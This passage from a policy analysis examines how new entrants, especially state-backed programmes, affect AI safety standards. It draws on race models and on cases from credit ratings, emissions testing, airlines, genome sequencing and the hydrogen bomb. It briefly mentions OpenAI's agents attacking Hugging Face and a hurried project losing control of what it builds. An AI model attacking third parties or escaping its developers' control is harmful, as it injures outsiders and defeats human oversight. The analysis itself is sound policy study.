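A taxpayer-funded programme can delay a model for a year to test it without losing customers or investors. But its funding depends on politicians, who may want a success before the next election or budget. Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for a $1.2 billion budget for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, FedScoop reports, and a Senate committee proposed at most $468 million for work related to Genesis. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, has called Congress his highest priority. Someone in his position has much the same reason to show results early as a start-up founder does.

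A state can also keep a programme secret in ways that a company can't, and punish employees who talk about it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, handles classified AI development within the Genesis Mission (Jamison, 2026, *The Genesis Mission*). A classified model is unlikely to have a public system card, and outside researchers can't test it. Its developers would also find it hard to learn from accidents at other secret programmes, or to warn anyone about their own. But secrecy also slows imitators, because they can't distil a model they can't use.

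Good security is the clearest advantage of state involvement. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of protection. The highest is meant to stop the best-resourced operations of the most capable states, and RAND thought companies would need help from the national security community to reach it. Governments also have classified knowledge that companies are not allowed to see. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration built a filter to detect dangerous questions about nuclear weapons, and the filter would have been hard to check without such knowledge. A government can give both kinds of help to several companies at once without running its own laboratory.

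Military aims have mixed effects on safety. Armed forces test weapons for years because a weapon that fails can kill the people using it, and that habit could carry over to AI. But they also value speed, and they want abilities that safety frameworks treat as dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

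Military buyers can also press a company to relax its own rules. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. The dispute was about permitted uses, not testing, but other developers will have noticed that a refusal can lead to such a designation. A new entrant that needs a government contract to survive would find it harder to refuse than Anthropic did.

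### A government that regulates a race it has joined

In October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force rather than a laboratory, to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the role of the federal government, so the report is due around the start of February 2027. Clayton, who leads the task force and is also the director of national intelligence, told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high."

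The other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. One leader may have to investigate a developer whose model another wants to buy. The Force will also review how companies report breaches and other incidents, and recommend ways to improve the federal response under existing law.

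The Justice Department has combined the two roles in a similar way. Its AI task force, announced in November, will coordinate prosecutions and civil cases and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It may well do both jobs honestly. But if a safety rule would delay the best American model by three months, officials who have promised to keep the country ahead have a reason to oppose it that an ordinary regulator wouldn't have.

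A government that both backs AI companies and regulates them has a conflict of interest. Chinese authorities approve chatbots for public release while city governments own shares in the companies that make them. In Abu Dhabi, the national security adviser chairs the main AI company. The usual remedy is to separate the roles, as the US Congress did in 1974 when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

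A government with a stake in AI may still be a better regulator in some respects. It has staff who have seen the systems work, so companies can't easily mislead it. An owner can also order a halt immediately, whereas a regulator may have to go through the courts. And a government that owns an AI company would get the blame for an accident, which could make it more careful than one that only licenses private firms. Much depends on whether people outside the programme, such as legislators and auditors, can find out what it is doing.

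### National-security exemptions

Laws on AI often leave out the programmes with the strongest reasons for secrecy. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a similar exemption. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves out national defence and doesn't require governments to apply it to their national security activities. China's rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so a laboratory that develops a model only for the state falls outside them.

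The European exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for defence, so a company that sells the same system to an army and to the public must still follow the Act for its civilian uses. A defence ministry that trains a system for its own use is exempt. The safety rules therefore apply to a state programme mostly when it works through an ordinary commercial developer, as Genesis does, and not when the state develops the system itself.

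In the United States, the gap comes from federalism as much as from the wording of the laws. California, New York and Illinois have the main laws on frontier AI, and the Constitution generally prevents states from regulating the federal government's own operations. A federal laboratory could therefore probably train a model far above California's compute threshold without publishing a framework. Contractors usually have to obey state law, but California lets developers redact published documents to protect national security.

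An exempt programme can still have strict rules of its own. In October 2024 President Biden's administration issued a framework for AI in national security that banned some uses, including removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. But an administration can withdraw such rules without a vote, and may do so without announcing it.

Governments would probably not have accepted the AI Act if it had covered their armed forces and intelligence agencies, so exempting them may have been necessary to get safety rules for everyone else. That compromise looks reasonable while companies build most frontier models, but if a government built the most capable system itself, the exemption would cover the model that most needed testing.

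### One national project or several?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. It proposed long-term government contracts with leading AI companies and military priority for the components they need. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a fuller case in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to determine military power and thinks start-ups can't protect it from Chinese spies. In his view, a government-led project could bring together the best researchers and most of the chips, secure the weights and get well ahead. It could then use some of that lead to improve safety, for example by pausing for several months at the most dangerous stage, which would be too risky for a company with a rival close behind.

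Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a national project might carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, roughly ten thousand times as many as were used to train GPT-4.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024), from the research group Forethought, compares a single project with several. A merger would end the race among Western developers but might make China race harder, so the overall effect on racing is unclear. The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer points of entry to protect and more help from the state, but it would be a more valuable target for spies, and a government could help several companies to protect themselves. The deciding consideration is concentration of power. Whoever directs a single project controls the strongest system in the world, whereas having several projects gives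 companies, courts and legislators access to AI of roughly equal strength and lets outsiders notice an abuse. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising would be a mistake, but they are very uncertain and would rather work on making either arrangement safer than push for one of them.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) reject the race itself in *The Manhattan Trap*. They start from the assumptions of its supporters, namely that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. Three dangers follow:

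1. A rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy has a reason to attack before the project succeeds.
2. A project in a hurry is more likely to lose control of what it builds, in which case nobody wins.
3. If it does succeed, the people in charge of it have more power than any court or parliament can check, so the country that raced to protect its democracy may lose it.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, much like the stag hunt described earlier, and that verified cooperation would serve both sides better.

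In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the effect of a national merger on safety depends heavily on how foreign rivals react. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level can't exceed its lead over any rival divided by that rival's enmity. An American company might be 0.1 ahead of a domestic rival with an enmity of 0.2, and 0.4 ahead of a Chinese rival with an enmity of 1. The domestic rival would allow a safety level of 0.5, but the Chinese one allows only 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Merging the two American companies doesn't change the risk by itself, because the Chinese rival already set the lower limit. If the merged project pools its chips and extends its lead over China to 0.6, the risk falls to 40 per cent. If China responds with a crash programme and cuts the lead to 0.2, the risk rises to 80 per cent.

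The three positions differ on the value of a large lead. Aschenbrenner thinks a project could get one and use it for safety. Katzke and Futerman think the rival would attack or rush before the project got that far ahead. Hadshar and Davidson could accept that the lead was real and still object to one group of people controlling it.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that the lead would be decisive. He argues that even a very capable AI couldn't reliably destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, because nobody can rehearse such an attack and the defender can use decoys and move its weapons. His argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. If he is right, China would have less reason to attack an American project, and the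 United States would have less reason to start one. He worries more about AI that helps small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe. Even if Fearon is right, a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons may strike first. Mueller suggests three ways to prevent this: protect the project so that an attack would probably fail, threaten retaliation, or offer the rival something (such as openness or a share of the technology) that makes peace more attractive. Threatening retaliation works poorly against sabotage or hacking, because the victim may not know who did it.

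### What happens when rivals can't see each other's progress

A state that launches a secret programme changes what its rivals know as well as how many there are. Trager and his co-authors study this by adding luck to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. A state's performance is still its capability minus its safety level, but the better performer no longer wins for certain. If its performance is *d* higher, its chance of winning is

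1/(1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. When *m* is 0 the winner is a matter of pure luck, and when it is very large the slightest advantage settles the result.

If two states are equally capable and each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, their safety level *s* can be found by comparing the gain and loss from a small cut. A cut of ε raises a state's chance of winning by *m*ε/4. Winning is worth *s*, so the expected gain is *ms*ε/4. But the state would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its technology is now more dangerous by ε, an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = 2/*m*. The table shows the results of this formula, and of the same calculation when everybody knows that one state's capability is 0.5 higher.

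| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance that a performance lead of 0.2 wins | Risk of disaster, equal states | Risk of disaster, one state 0.5 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0% | 8% |
| 6 | 77% | 67% | 52% |
| 20 | 98% | 90% | 59% |

When luck matters a lot, evenly matched states have no reason to cut corners, and a gap between them adds a little risk because the weaker state gambles on cutting them and sometimes wins. When skill matters more, close races are the most dangerous. A state-backed entrant that catches up with the leader could therefore do little harm in the first case and a great deal in the second.

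Knowing a rival's capability can calm a race or speed it up, depending partly on decisiveness (*m*). With µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Trager and his colleagues find that openness is safer when *m* is below 6, but above 6 it is safer for each state to know only its own capability. They expect decisiveness to be high when a technology builds on an existing one. That probably describes a government that buys more chips to train a larger version of a familiar kind of model, so publishing the model's test scores might make the race less safe. The description fits a government searching for a wholly new method less well.

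The model assumes that states lacking information about their rivals still make sensible guesses. Real governments can be badly wrong about a rival, as the United States was about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, and a government that overestimates the other side may rush when it is already ahead. So the model's limited support for secrecy is not a good reason to keep rivals uninformed.

It also matters whether only the winner can cause a disaster. In an extension of the model, the loser's tests are dangerous too. If both states contribute equally to the risk, the enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, each chooses 55 per cent of the safety level it would choose if only the winner were dangerous. The reduction can be smaller, or zero, if the state would otherwise have been fully safe with something to spare. Each state bears all of the lost speed from its own caution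 but gets only half of the benefit.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), considers a lagging state that can either use a technology now or wait until it understands it better. The state waits if it is only moderately hostile or too far behind to have much chance. If it is capable and very hostile, it cuts corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up, which is the opposite of the usual worry about entrants. Helping such a rival catch up could therefore be safer than keeping it slightly behind, though a government would need courage to try this.

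The paper also finds that making a technology safer can increase the risk of disaster. In an invented example, a state chooses between a cautious version of a technology, with a 5 per cent chance of disaster and an even chance of winning, and a powerful version, with a 40 per cent chance of disaster and an 80 per cent chance of winning. Winning is worth 1 to the state, a rival's victory 0.5 and a disaster 0. The cautious version is worth 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71, and the powerful one 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54, so the state chooses the cautious version. If researchers halve the powerful version's chance of disaster to 20 per cent, its value rises to 0.72, so the state switches and the chance of disaster rises from 5 to 20 per cent.

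If the two sides are bitter enemies, so that a rival's victory is worth nothing, the state prefers the powerful version from the start (0.48 against 0.475), and the same research cuts the risk from 40 to 20 per cent. Safety discoveries therefore help more reliably between enemies, who are already taking the risk, than between mild rivals. Stafford and colleagues add that a large enough improvement always helps.

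None of these models settles whether states should hurry. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the long period before AGI is the most dangerous because governments can misjudge each other's progress and intentions, and that a faster and more open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage, who once worked on policy at OpenAI, replies in effect that speed makes developers cut corners. A government could publish more about its programme without accelerating it, which would address part of Kreps's concern without raising Brundage's objection. This would be difficult, though, because governments in a close race have the most to hide.

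The United States and China have made a modest start on sharing more information about AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two governments had agreed to begin talks by November. They have also discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, but according to VOA, it was not yet working in mid-November, and officials still mainly contacted each other directly. Trump and Xi then agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that they didn't put this in any written statement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

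Such a promise would be hard to check because military and civilian AI can run on the same chips and use the same models. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND collection that inspectors could tell them apart only by looking deep into a state's military and economic secrets, which no government would allow. They suggest that the leading states and companies form a cartel and agree to make military systems recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts. A state-backed programme outside the cartel would have no contracts to lose, so the cartel's members would need to offer it something else, most obviously chips.

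## What entry did to standards in other industries

Frontier AI is too young and has too few developers for anyone to have measured properly how entry changes its safety standards. Economists have tried to measure this effect in older industries, where a newcomer grew quickly in some markets and slowly in others, or where thousands of small businesses faced different numbers of rivals. Most of these entrants wanted to make money, so they are a better guide to neolabs and technology firms than to state-backed programmes, which have more in common with government weapons and space projects.

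### Fitch and the bond raters

A credit rating agency grades borrowers by how likely they are to repay, from AAA at the top to D for default. Grades of BBB− and above count as investment grade, and many funds are not allowed to hold anything lower. The borrower usually pays for the grade, while investors read it for free, so an agency that grades generously pleases its customers but harms the investors who rely on its grades.

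Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the bond rating business in the United States. Fitch had existed since 1913 but stayed small until new managers refinanced it in 1989. After a merger in 1997 and two acquisitions in 2000, it was a serious competitor. Its share of bond ratings in a typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses data from 1995 to 2006 and compares industries in which Fitch grew at different rates. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, Fitch's average share of ratings rose from 17 to 42 per cent in real estate but only from 12 to 15 per cent in air, road and pipeline transport. If competition affects standards, S&P and Moody's should have changed their grading more in industries where Fitch's share grew more.

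A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's market share was associated with a rating one step higher for about one company in five. The figure falls to one in nine, and is only marginally significant, after controlling for each company's finances and permanent characteristics. Ratings also became less informative.

| Measure of S&P's and Moody's ratings | Where Fitch's share was low | Where it was high |
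|---|---|---|
| How many times likelier a company below investment grade was to default within three years than one above it (S&P only) | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Share of the remaining variation in bond yields that ratings explain | 14% | 8% |

The default figures compare a Fitch share of 13 per cent with one of 31 per cent. They are less reliable than they look, because only 186 companies in the data defaulted, 40 of which had been investment grade.

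Another possible explanation is that Fitch grew fastest in industries where grades were rising anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that it did better where borrowing or profits were growing, and the bonds it rated tended to have lower grades from the other two agencies. When they replaced Fitch's actual share with one predicted from its 1995 share, the estimated effect was about fifteen times as large as with the actual share and the same controls. They take this as support for the direction of the effect but warn against relying on its size. A jump that large could also mean the predicted share reflects something other than competition.

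Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after controlling for unobserved industry effects. The earlier study had already controlled for permanent differences between industries, such as the steady income of utilities, but that doesn't account for changes that happened while Fitch was growing. If property companies became sounder in those years in ways their accounts didn't reveal, S&P would have been right to raise their grades, and the earlier study would have wrongly attributed the increase to competition from Fitch. It is harder to see why such changes would make ratings worse at predicting defaults, so part of the earlier study's argument probably still holds.

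A later review, *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2017), finds a strong link between competition and inflated ratings for structured products, which are securities built from pools of loans such as mortgages, but considers the question open for corporate bonds. By June 2009, 90 per cent of the collateralised debt obligations (one kind of structured product) that S&P had rated AAA when they were issued in 2005 to 2007 had lost that grade. Competition was only one of several possible causes, but it might do more harm in this market because the issuer of a structured product can withhold the information an agency needs and take its business to a more generous one. S&P and Moody's rate nearly all American corporate bonds using public accounts, whether or not the borrower pays them.

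Evidence from Japan is consistent with Becker and Milbourn's. HKUST's *Market power and credit ratings globally and Japan* (2023) summarises a study which found that S&P's grades for Japanese companies rose relative to its grades elsewhere after JCR, a large local agency, gained official recognition in the United States around 2007. But keeping competitors out doesn't guarantee strict grading. American regulations of 1975 made it harder to enter the ratings business, and according to *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, companies first rated Baa (Moody's lowest investment grade) after the change were 19 per cent more likely to fall below investment grade than those rated Baa before it. The same regulations also made investors more dependent on ratings, so it isn't clear how much of this increase came from the lack of competition.

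### Standard & Poor's among the insurers

Moody's told the American securities regulator in 2002 that newcomers tended to compete by offering higher grades. S&P had recently done the opposite in rating the financial strength of American insurers, a market where A.M. Best had faced almost no competition for most of the twentieth century. S&P started rating property and liability insurers in the late 1980s, and the number with full S&P ratings grew from 25 in 1992 to more than 250 by the end of the decade.

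Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, explain why a newcomer might choose to be strict. A single agency benefits from sorting insurers into a few broad grades. The strongest insurers in each grade then look no better than the weakest, so they will pay a second agency to set them apart, which a lenient agency would not do.

To test this, Doherty and colleagues used insurers' accounts and the record of insolvencies to estimate, for each year from 1989 to 2000, each insurer's chance of failing within a year. Up to 1998, the average insurer that asked for an S&P rating was 56 per cent less likely to fail than the average one rated by A.M. Best, yet the two agencies' average grades were about the same. When both rated the same insurer in the same year, S&P gave the lower grade 38 per cent of the time and the higher grade only 4 per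 cent. After adjusting for insurers' choice of whether to be rated by S&P, they estimated that S&P's standards were stricter by 0.43 of a grade on a four-grade scale.

These results mostly describe the entrant, and the evidence that the incumbent improved is thinner. In 1992 A.M. Best split its top grade of A+ into A++ and A+, and said the new grade would have a higher standard. The insurers it rated A++ had an estimated chance of failure of 0.18 per cent, against 0.27 per cent for the rest. Doherty and colleagues grant that this isn't conclusive. A.M. Best had already faced criticism after a crisis in liability insurance in the 1980s, and might have refined its grades without S&P. S&P's special appeal to the strongest insurers also faded during the 1990s, so strictness may have helped it enter the market more than it helped it grow.

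### Why the two markets differed

Becker and Milbourn think that agencies grade honestly mainly to protect their reputations, which bring them future profits. A simple condition makes the argument easier to follow. Let *V* be the value of an agency's future profits, *q* the chance that inflating its grades will cost it those profits, and *G* what it gains by inflating them. The agency stays honest as long as

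*qV* > *G*.

With invented values of *V* = 1,000, *q* = 0.2 and *G* = 150, honesty is worth 200 and inflating grades is worth 150, so the agency is honest. If an entrant takes a third of its future profits, honesty is worth only 133, and the agency gains more by inflating. But an entrant can also raise *q*, because customers who distrust one agency can switch to another and two sets of grades are easier to check than one. If *q* rises to 0.3, honesty is worth 200 again.

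*q* seems to have risen in insurance. Companies that buy complicated commercial cover care whether the insurer will still exist when they claim, and their brokers often avoid insurers with weak ratings. Insurers weren't required to have a second rating, so they paid for one only if those buyers would learn something from it. In the bond market, by contrast, rules tied to investment grade make the grade valuable even when it conveys little information. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann find that companies get extra bond ratings mainly to satisfy such rules, and that these ratings add no significant information about credit quality. Default can also come decades after the first rating, which keeps *q* low.

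The number of competitors may matter too. Insurance ratings went from one main agency to two, while bond ratings went from two to three. A second agency gives customers their first alternative, whereas a third divides the profits further when customers already have a choice. This explanation is plausible, but two cases are too few to establish a general rule.

The same incumbents can react differently to different entrants. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, finds that S&P's and Moody's grades rose after Fitch gained market share and fell after DBRS, another newcomer, did. The incumbents apparently matched Fitch's generous grades but distanced themselves from DBRS, which also seems to have been fairly lenient. Pressure from regulators made all the agencies less inclined to use high grades to win business.

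### Garages that sell a pass

Many American states require exhaust tests for cars and license private garages to do them. A driver with an old car wants it to pass, but a dishonest pass harms everyone who breathes the air. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. New garages used leniency to attract business, at least where state price restrictions kept them from charging less.

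The study could not observe cheating directly, so it inferred leniency from pass rates, and neighbourhoods with many garages may differ in other ways. But losing customers after failing their cars would give garages a motive to cheat. An earlier study, *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2002), found the same motive in California, where drivers were 30 per cent more likely to return to a garage that had passed them than to one that had failed them.

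A small rise in pass rates can hide a lot of cheating, because most cars would pass an honest test. Suppose 6 per cent of cars are too dirty to pass. If a new competitor pushes the pass rate from 94 to 95 per cent, one in six of those dirty cars is passing.

Pierce and Snyder had also followed individual inspectors in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (2008). Inspectors who worked at several garages adjusted their pass rates almost immediately to match the garage they were in. This casts doubt on the idea that new hires bring safety norms to an AI entrant, because a researcher from a careful laboratory may stop running tests at a company where nobody else runs them.

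### Airlines after 1978

The United States freed its airlines to choose their own routes and fares in 1978, and dozens of new carriers entered the market. Safety rules stayed in force. An airline still needed a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it could carry passengers, and FAA inspectors could ground it afterwards.

*New Entrants and Safety* (Kanafani and Keeler, 1989) found no significant sign that new airlines did worse than established ones on accidents and other indicators of safety, though many people had expected them to be dangerous. The industry's fatal accident rate also kept falling after deregulation.

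Accidents are so rare, however, that a few years of data can easily fail to reveal a real difference. Suppose that established airlines have one fatal accident in every 2 million flights and that the new airlines have made 3 million flights in total. One would expect 1.5 fatal accidents from the new airlines if they were equally safe, and three if they were twice as dangerous. Even if they were twice as dangerous, there would be a 20 per cent chance of one accident or none. This problem is much worse for catastrophes that have never happened, so an AI developer's clean record is almost no evidence of how likely it is to cause one.

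Rose (1990) looked for a less direct effect in *Profitability and Product Quality*, using data on 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986. Lower profits were associated with more accidents and incidents, mainly among smaller airlines. Entry usually reduces profits, so it could reduce safety in this way even if the new airlines were as careful as the existing ones. The correlation doesn't prove that low profits cause accidents, because bad management could cause both. Any such effect was also too weak to stop the industry as a whole from becoming safer.

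The airline ValuJet shows what can go wrong with a single entrant. It started flying in October 1993 with two old aircraft and had about fifty by the spring of 1996. It kept fares low partly by leaving maintenance to contractors. On 11 May 1996, one of its planes caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Its cargo included expired oxygen generators that contractors had removed from other ValuJet aircraft, shipped without safety caps, and labeled as empty.

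Others had seen problems at ValuJet before the crash. In 1995 the Defense Department inspected the airline, found serious deficiencies, and refused to let it carry military personnel. In February 1996 FAA staff drafted a memo suggesting that the agency consider recertifying ValuJet, but the agency didn't act on it. Passengers, who had seen neither the inspection nor the memo, kept buying the cheap tickets. In October 1996 a report by Congress's audit office, *New Airlines Illustrate Long-Standing Problems in FAA's Inspection Program*, found that airlines in their first five years had higher accident and incident rates, on average, than established ones. This is in some tension with Kanafani and Keeler's result, although the audit covered a later group of airlines, many of which had no serious trouble.

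The crash of a new entrant, ValuJet, killed 110 people and led to a higher safety standard for every airline. The FAA grounded ValuJet in June 1996 and let it fly again at the end of September. The same year, Congress removed the agency's duty to promote air travel, which critics thought had made it too lenient with a fast-growing airline. The FAA also began to examine new airlines more closely, and in 1998 it required smoke detectors and fire suppression in cargo holds like the one where the fire began. Accident investigators had been asking for such protection for years.

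### Celera and the human genome

The Human Genome Project, a public effort that began in 1990, aimed to read all 3 billion letters of human DNA by 2005 for about $3 billion. Its members had an unusually strong norm of openness. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, they agreed to put new stretches of sequence online within 24 hours, before publishing anything about them. By 1998 they had finished only a few per cent of the genome.

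In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a maker of scientific instruments announced the company that became Celera. It planned to sequence the human genome in three years, for about a tenth of the budget of the publicly funded Human Genome Project, and to sell access to the data. Within days the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, doubled its support for the public project. That autumn the project moved its completion date up to 2003 and added a "working draft", due in 2001. It later moved the draft up to 2000, and the two sides announced their drafts together at the White House that June.

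Celera is one of the clearest examples of an entrant making an incumbent hurry, though some of the speed came from a much faster sequencing machine that arrived at about the same time, which Celera's parent company made and sold to both sides. The public project also got faster partly by publishing a draft with roughly 150,000 gaps. Some of its scientists worried that nobody would pay to finish the sequence once politicians had celebrated the draft. The funders did pay, and the version of April 2003 had fewer than 400 gaps. The early draft lowered the standard for a few years but gave researchers something useful in the meantime.

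The norm of immediate release survived at the public project, even though Celera used the public data in its own version. The project's funders made release a condition of their grants. Celera's arrival also gave the project's leaders a reason to publish faster, because Celera could no longer sell anything they had put online. Celera never adopted the norm. It published a paper on its sequence in 2001 but kept the data on its own website, where companies needed a contract and academics could download only a limited amount for free. It put the sequence in the public database in 2005, after giving up on selling it.

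Williams measured the effect of those restrictions in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). About 1,700 genes were initially available only from Celera, and each became free when the public project resequenced it, by 2003 at the latest. Williams compared these genes with others, and followed individual genes before and after they became free. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on a gene by 20 to 30 per cent. A gap remained years after the restrictions ended, perhaps because researchers had already built up their knowledge of other genes. Williams and Bhaven Sampat later found no comparable effect from gene patents, so the damage may have come more from restricted access to the data than from ownership.

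This comparison doesn't measure whether Celera's entry was good for science overall. It assumes that the same genes would have been freely available on the same dates without Celera, but some might have become available a year or two later. The benefit of getting the other 25,000 or so genes sooner could still outweigh the loss of a quarter of the research on 1,700 genes for several years, though nobody knows how much sooner they became available.

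### Which way frontier AI falls

| Condition | Where entry seems to have lowered standards | Where standards held or rose |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Borrowers who want a high grade, drivers who want a pass | Strong insurers who want to stand out, public funders who require openness |
| Whether buyers can see quality | Bond defaults come years after the rating | Brokers and corporate buyers compare insurers closely |
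| Whether a regulator inspects | Checks on garages leave room for cheating | The FAA certifies and inspects airlines |
| Who bears the harm | Investors, people who breathe the air | Airlines lose aircraft, customers and sometimes their certificates |

AI developers earn most of their money from people who use the models, which is a better arrangement than having borrowers pay for their own credit ratings. Customers reward accurate and useful models, but they don't pay for protection against a stranger's attack. They may also switch to a more permissive rival if a safeguard blocks harmless requests, as drivers go to another garage when their car fails a test. Customers' incentives in frontier AI therefore favour everyday quality but not protection against catastrophic risk.

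Auditors of AI companies are a much closer match for the rating agencies. Under the White House accord, each developer hires its own outside auditor. If many firms start competing for that work, developers can choose the least demanding, so entry among auditors could do more harm than entry among developers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as complying when it wasn't, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each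 one contributed, but AI developers or their regulators could copy the whole arrangement fairly cheaply.

Askell and colleagues pointed out that buyers of AI can't judge how safe a complex model is, which makes frontier AI more like bond ratings than insurance ratings. It could become more like insurance ratings if banks, hospitals or governments demanded evidence of safety before buying, since an entrant might then win the most careful customers by being strict, as S&P did. Independent trackers such as Gray Swan's make that a little more likely. A large buyer can also discover things that ordinary customers can't, as the Pentagon did when it inspected ValuJet, though that inspection protected only the military's own passengers.

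Developers don't need a certificate to start training a frontier model in the United States, and government testing is still voluntary, so an AI entrant faces less inspection than ValuJet did. ValuJet's certificate did not keep it safe, because the FAA had approved a tiny airline and failed to keep up as it grew. A rich AI entrant can also grow quickly, so a single review at the start would soon be out of date. Requiring a new review whenever a developer's compute or number of users grows by some multiple would work better.

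The harm from an AI accident can fall on the developer, its customers or people with no connection to either. When the cause is easy to trace, as it was after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the developer suffers and, like an airline after a crash, has a reason to take more care. When a criminal uses an open-weight model, the victims may never learn which model it was, and the developer loses little, like a garage that passed a car that should have failed its emissions test. The worst accidents fit neither pattern, because they could leave no one to apply the lesson. Aviation became safe partly by investigating one crash after another, and after each crash there were still airlines, regulators and passengers to act on the findings.

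## What earlier state entries into dangerous technologies show

The best-documented cases of states entering dangerous fields come from nuclear weapons, human spaceflight and biological weapons. When a new state entered one of these fields, the states already in it often sped up their own work, but they sometimes also wrote rules to keep out further entrants.

### The Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

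The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. In 1945 most American atomic scientists had predicted a gap of four or five years, but the physicist Herbert York points out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that few officials remembered this. The director of Los Alamos, the main American weapons laboratory, proposed a six-day working week and more staff. Several scientists and politicians also wanted a rapid effort to build the hydrogen bomb, which they expected to be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

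The government's senior scientific advisers on atomic energy, the General Advisory Committee (1949), opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. Six of the eight members present wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. They argued that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough for retaliation and that American restraint would set an example. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested a worldwide pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because any country developing the bomb would have to test it, and the test would probably be detectable.

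The Atomic Energy Commission (1949) split three to two against building the hydrogen bomb, or Super, for the time being. All five members agreed that it might add little to America's destructive capacity by 1956, and that they didn't yet know whether ten such explosions would dangerously pollute the atmosphere. But Gordon Dean, in the minority, warned that renouncing the weapon would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. He and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet government in secret and build the bomb if that failed. President Truman sided with the supporters. His *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), issued on 31 January, directed the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including this one. Acting defence secretary William Foster later raised the same fear in a letter published by the State Department, urging faster work because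 it would be "disastrous" if the Russians developed the bomb first.

York thinks the United States could safely have waited. It tested a 10-megaton device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. If the Americans had started their full programme only after August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a smaller, partly thermonuclear bomb, York estimates that they would have had the Super between September 1955 and April 1956. Even in his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would have got it at about the same time. He thinks it more likely that the Soviet programme would have taken years longer without the American example, and perhaps without fallout from the 1952 test to analyse.

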